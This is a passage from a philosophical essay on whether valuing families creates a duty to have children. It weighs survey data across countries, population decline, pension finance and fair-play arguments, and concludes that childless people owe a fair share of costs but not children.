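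People who make this error often say "That's just part of life here" or get impatient with the person who complains. We can respond by asking whether we would accept the same harm from something we didn't care about. Suppose a visitor with no interest in cars enjoyed the noise of a machine that gave off the same fumes, and ran it outside the school for ten minutes every afternoon. The town would make him switch it off. If the parents think their engines are different, they have to explain how, and loving their cars isn't enough, since he loves his machine.

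## A full judgement: a country that values having children

Hardly anyone would tell the bus rider that she owes the town a car, but many would tell her that she ought to have children. Parents say it to their grown children, and politicians worried about empty schools say it to everyone. They often argue, "We value families here, so people who can have children ought to." Like the argument about cars, this argument lacks a principle that links the valuing to the duty. But there may be a good one in this case, because a country needs children in a way that it doesn't need old cars.

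### What people value and what they call a duty

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries how important family is to them and whether they agree that having children is a duty towards society. In Iraq in 2018, 97.3 per cent of respondents called family very important (*Important in life*, 2023), and 84.5 per cent of the same sample accepted the duty (*Duty towards society to have children (Q37)*, 2023). Someone who knew only the Iraqi results might think that the two views go together.

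| Country | Call family very important (%) | Agree that having children is a duty (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2018 | 97.3 | 84.5 | 6.8 |
| Taiwan, 2019 | 90.6 | 53.3 | 30.3 |
| Chile, 2018 | 93.3 | 32.5 | 34.1 |
| Czechia, 2022 (family) | 79.2 | 27.9 | not given |

In the World Values Survey, Chileans were almost as attached to their families as Iraqis, but slightly more of them rejected the duty than accepted it, and another 29 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. The survey found a little less attachment to family in Taiwan than in Chile, but a narrow majority there accepted the duty.

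These are raw counts of respondents, not adjusted to match the population, so differences of a few points mean little. The Czech row is the least reliable because its family figure is from the World Values Survey, while its duty figure is from a list in Brilliant Maps' *It Is A Duty Towards Society To Have Children?*, which gives no year for it and may describe a different sample. People may also be more willing to give a respectable answer to an interviewer than on a web form, but that can't explain the gap between Iraq and Chile, because GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* lists personal interviews for both.

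Other countries differ even more about whether having children is a duty. Our World in Data's *Family is very important to people around the world* shows that more than 80 per cent of people call family important in all but six countries. Yet agreement that having children is a duty ranges from 82.7 per cent in Bulgaria to 4.1 per cent in Denmark and 3.1 per cent in the Netherlands, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Commitment to Family in Increasingly Post-Christian Europe*. In the United States, the World Values Survey found that 10.5 per cent agreed and 55.1 per cent disagreed.

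So the first line of the argument is true almost everywhere, at least as a claim about families. But the defender needs the country to value *having children*, and the survey question about family doesn't measure that. A woman who rings her mother every evening and has never wanted a baby can truthfully say that family is very important to her.

European surveys have asked about childlessness more directly. One asked whether a woman or man has to have children to be fulfilled, and another asked how much people approve or disapprove if someone chooses never to have any. *Measuring attitudes towards voluntary childlessness* (Szalma, Heers and Tanturri, 2025) compared the answers in 27 countries and found that the two questions measure different attitudes. Where more people are childless, respondents are more likely to approve of the choice, but no more likely to think that people can be fulfilled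 without children. The fulfilment question is about what makes a life go well, whereas the approval question comes closer to what people may do. Someone can think her childless brother is missing the best thing in life without thinking he has done anything wrong.

It is still a safe guess that most countries value having children. The defender can have that premise.

### Whether having children is good

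We can call having children good without appealing to anybody's approval. Many parents get more joy from their children than from anything else, and strangers benefit too, because some of those children will become the nurses who care for them. These benefits would be just as real in a country that didn't value having children.

Whether the child gains is a much harder question. If a couple decide against having a baby, the child never exists, so it is difficult to say whom they have deprived. But a happy life seems good, and a world with one more happy life in it seems better in at least that respect.

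Critics of utilitarianism, the view that we ought to produce as much happiness as possible, have argued that it would oblige people to have large numbers of happy children. Narveson (1967) replied that this objection seems plausible partly because people confuse the question of whether we should have a child for the sake of that child's own happiness with the question of whether we should have one for the sake of other people, such as the parents or those who might benefit from what the child goes on to do. The second question is much less puzzling, because those people already exist or will exist anyway.

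Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, economists at the University of Texas, accept both kinds of reason in *After the Spike* (2025). They expect the world's population to peak within decades and then shrink quickly, because women in most countries now have too few children to replace their own generation. They think this would be a great loss. People come up with ideas that everyone else can use, so a smaller population would make slower progress, and good lives are worth having for their own sake.

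An obvious objection is that fewer people would do less damage to the climate. Spears and Geruso answer that the decline will come too late, since countries have to cut their emissions in the next few decades, while the population is still large. That seems right about the climate but less convincing about forests and wild animals, which would presumably benefit from a smaller population whenever it came.

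Having children is therefore usually good, if the parents want them and can look after them. I put the least weight on the child's own benefit, but the defender's argument doesn't depend on it.

### Whether each person has to

Spears and Geruso accept that more births would be good, but they deny that this settles whether any particular woman must have a baby. They hold that nobody should force or require people to have children, or to refrain from having them, and they want societies to make parenthood easier.

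The Israeli philosopher Saul Smilansky goes further. In *Is There a Moral Obligation to Have Children?* (1995), he weighs many arguments on both sides and concludes that, under certain conditions, many people are under "some moral requirement" to try to have children and raise them. He calls this counter-intuitive, but he also says that a strict obligation is rare and that milder "inclining moral considerations" in favour of having children have a regular place in morality.

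His "requirement" is looser than a duty that people may blame you for neglecting. It could be a weak pro tanto obligation, so that a woman who can have children and doesn't may need some reason, though perhaps not a very weighty one. Or it could be a moral reason that makes having children admirable but leaves the choice open. Either way, Smilansky gives the defender much more support for "ought" than for "must", and this "ought" is a moral version of the one in "you really ought to visit Venice".

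Narveson rejects even a general duty to promote happiness. Narveson's *Population and Having Children Now* advises having children if you want them, their prospects are decent, you can afford them, and you don't injure others by having them. People who don't want any may go without.

Some philosophers think that nearly all procreation is wrong. Plackovic (2022), in *Why (Even) an Anti-Natalist Should Accept a Duty to Procreate*, argues that their assumptions can support a duty to have children equally well. According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), Christine Overall's book *Why Have Children?* finds most arguments for the *permissibility* of having children bad or unpersuasive. She needn't conclude that having children is wrong, but if it is hard to argue well that people may have children, it will hardly be easier to argue that they must.

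The defender's best reply is to ask what would happen if everybody refused to have children. The human race would end, which seems terrible. But everybody would also starve if nobody farmed, and we conclude only that enough people must farm, not that each of us must.

Birth rates work the same way. A population without migration holds steady at about 2.1 children per woman. If 20 women in every 100 have none, the other 80 need to average about 2.6 each, which is high by current standards but not absurd. The OECD's *Society at a Glance 2024* (2024) puts the 2022 average across its mostly rich member countries at 1.51. If that continued, each generation would be about 72 per cent as large as the one before, and the grandchildren's generation about half the size of the grandparents'. This is a serious worry, and it gives a country a reason to want more births, but it doesn't settle who should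 have the children.

It's also unclear how many children would be enough. If a first child is compulsory because children are good, the same reason applies to a second and a fifth. The defender could stop at two because two children replace their parents, but then the requirement would depend on the need for replacement rather than the goodness of children.

Having a child also demands a great deal. The mother goes through nine months of pregnancy and risks injury, and the child then needs about twenty years of care. Moral duties can require large sacrifices, and we do expect people to make them for children they already have. Demanding a pregnancy from someone who doesn't want one is different, and enforcing that demand can do serious harm. In 1966 Romania's communist rulers banned abortion for most women and made childless adults pay extra tax. Births almost doubled the following year,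 but the rate then fell again as women turned to illegal abortions, which killed thousands of them. A defender can fairly say that a duty need not be a law, since we don't imprison people for breaking promises to friends. But even a duty backed only by blame would entitle other people to hold a woman's reluctance against her.

So no one is required to have children merely because doing so is good. This conclusion is weakest in extreme cases, when very few people can still have children and a great deal depends on them.

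### Where most people accept the duty

In Iraq, 84.5 per cent of those questioned say there *is* a duty to have children, so the defender can appeal to that instead of to what people value. In China the World Values Survey found that 75.1 per cent say so. Perhaps in such places the community's moral code requires people to have children.

Agreeing with a sentence in an interview doesn't quite amount to a social norm, though. We would also need to know how people treat a cousin who says at forty that she never wanted children. In a country where five in six people affirm the duty, her relatives would probably criticise her. Taiwan's case is less clear, with 53 per cent for the duty and 30 per cent against.

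In Georgia, 73.7 per cent of people accept the duty to have children, so suppose the country has such a norm. Now suppose a Georgian couple move to Amsterdam. A simple relativist has to say either that their duty ends when they move, or that they still have it and the Dutch couple next door do not. Either result would be easier to believe if something in the couples' circumstances explained it.

The Institute for Family Studies reports that 93 per cent of Georgians, but only 16 per cent of the Dutch, think adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. Christian Smith, a sociologist whom it consulted, attributes such differences to a mixture of religious history, traditional family culture and how well the welfare state looks after the old. Weak state support may be a reason for valuing children that an outsider could accept. If nobody but your children will feed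 you at eighty, a rule in favour of having children makes some sense. But this reason has more to do with prudence than with what you owe society, and it weakens once there is a decent pension.

So if most people accept a rule, we can expect the neighbours to demand that we follow it, but we still have to ask whether they are right. A relativist who thinks the community's code itself creates the duty will disagree, and I don't think one example can refute him. But even he can't infer the duty from the fact that a country values families, because Chile and Iraq value families almost equally and, on his view, only people in Iraq are likely to have the duty.

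### Pensions and a fair share

The defender may do better to talk about money. In many countries, today's workers pay for today's pensions. The contribution each worker has to make is the pension as a share of the average wage, multiplied by the number of pensioners per worker. If a pension is half the average wage:

- with three workers per pensioner, each worker pays about 17 per cent of his wages;
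- with two, he pays 25 per cent;
- with one and a half, he pays 33 per cent.

Low birth rates push a country down this list. DutchReview's *Over half of young Dutch people don’t want kids* reports that the economist Jona van Loenen has warned about the effects in the Netherlands. It also describes a February 2026 poll in which 53 per cent of 18 to 35-year-olds either didn't want children or were undecided. The Institute for Family Studies article argues that Europeans could best preserve their welfare for the old by having more children.

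This suggests an argument from fair play:

1. People without children will claim pensions and care that other people's children pay for and provide.
2. Parents bear most of the cost of bringing up those children.
3. Whoever willingly takes the benefits of a shared scheme owes a fair share of its costs.
4. So people without children owe a fair share of the cost of bringing up the next generation.

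This is a much better argument than the one about valuing families. Nobody forces pensioners to claim, so they aren't like someone who merely overhears a neighbour's broadcasts. But most parents have children because they want them, not to support a pension scheme. Childless people also pay taxes for schools they don't use and contributions for the generation before them. These points reduce the debt, and in some countries they may cancel it.

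If people still owe something, it is a share of a cost, which they can pay in money. Germany already has a charge something like this. Its constitutional court ruled in 2001 that parents shouldn't have to pay the same contributions to long-term care insurance as people without children, and childless adults now pay a surcharge of 0.6 per cent of their wages, or €240 a year on a salary of €40,000. Yet the World Values Survey found that only 23 per cent of Germans think having children is a duty, while 62 per cent disagree. Germans can consistently charge people for not raising children without thinking that those people ought to have had any.

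People can also contribute time, by fostering or by looking after a sister's sons every weekend. Szalma and colleagues note that family surveys often miss people who act as parents without any biological or legal tie to the child. A woman who has half raised two nephews has arguably contributed more to the next generation than a father who left when his son was one.

The weakness here is that old people need nurses as well as money. If there are too few young people, taxing the childless only determines who pays the higher price for scarce nurses. A government could spend the money on helping people have the children they want, and the young Dutch in the 2026 poll did mention difficulty finding housing. But they also mentioned not wanting children, which housing won't change, and payments to parents have usually raised birth rates only a little. Immigration can fill the gap for one country,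 but not for all of them at once if Spears and Geruso are right about where the world is heading. So the option of contributing in other ways defeats the duty to have children only as long as those other ways are good enough.

### What people without children owe

Someone who doesn't want children, in a country that values having them, owes her fair share of taxes like everyone else. She should also put up with some noise from children on trains. Her neighbours' commitment to their families deserves respect, so she shouldn't call them breeders, and she might swap shifts with a colleague whose daughter is in the school play. These duties don't require her to live as her neighbours do.

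She may owe particular people more. If she told her husband before the wedding that she wanted three children and has since changed her mind, he needs to know soon, while he can still decide what to do about it. He has a real complaint if she lets him wait ten years. Even then, she owes him honesty and perhaps a good deal of sympathy, but she does not owe him a pregnancy.

Her neighbours also owe it to her not to assume they know why she has no children. Szalma and colleagues point out that dividing childless people into those who chose it and those who suffered a misfortune leaves out many who meant to have children but kept putting it off until it was too late. Some had no partner at the right time. Someone who scolds a guest at a christening for not "doing her bit" usually doesn't know which of these applies to her.

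Someone who argues from "we value families" to "you must have a child" would have to show that too few births will cause serious harm, and that higher taxes, later retirement, immigration and better childcare won't prevent it. They would also have to explain why a particular woman should have the child when others may be more willing, and why the difference one child makes justifies what she would have to give up. I doubt anyone could do this in most countries today. It might be possible in an island colony of forty people that no ship will ever visit again, with six women young enough to have children and nobody else to look after the old. Even there, I'm not sure that a woman who refused would be doing wrong. If she would be, the reason is what would happen to the others, and that reason would still hold if the whole colony disliked babies.
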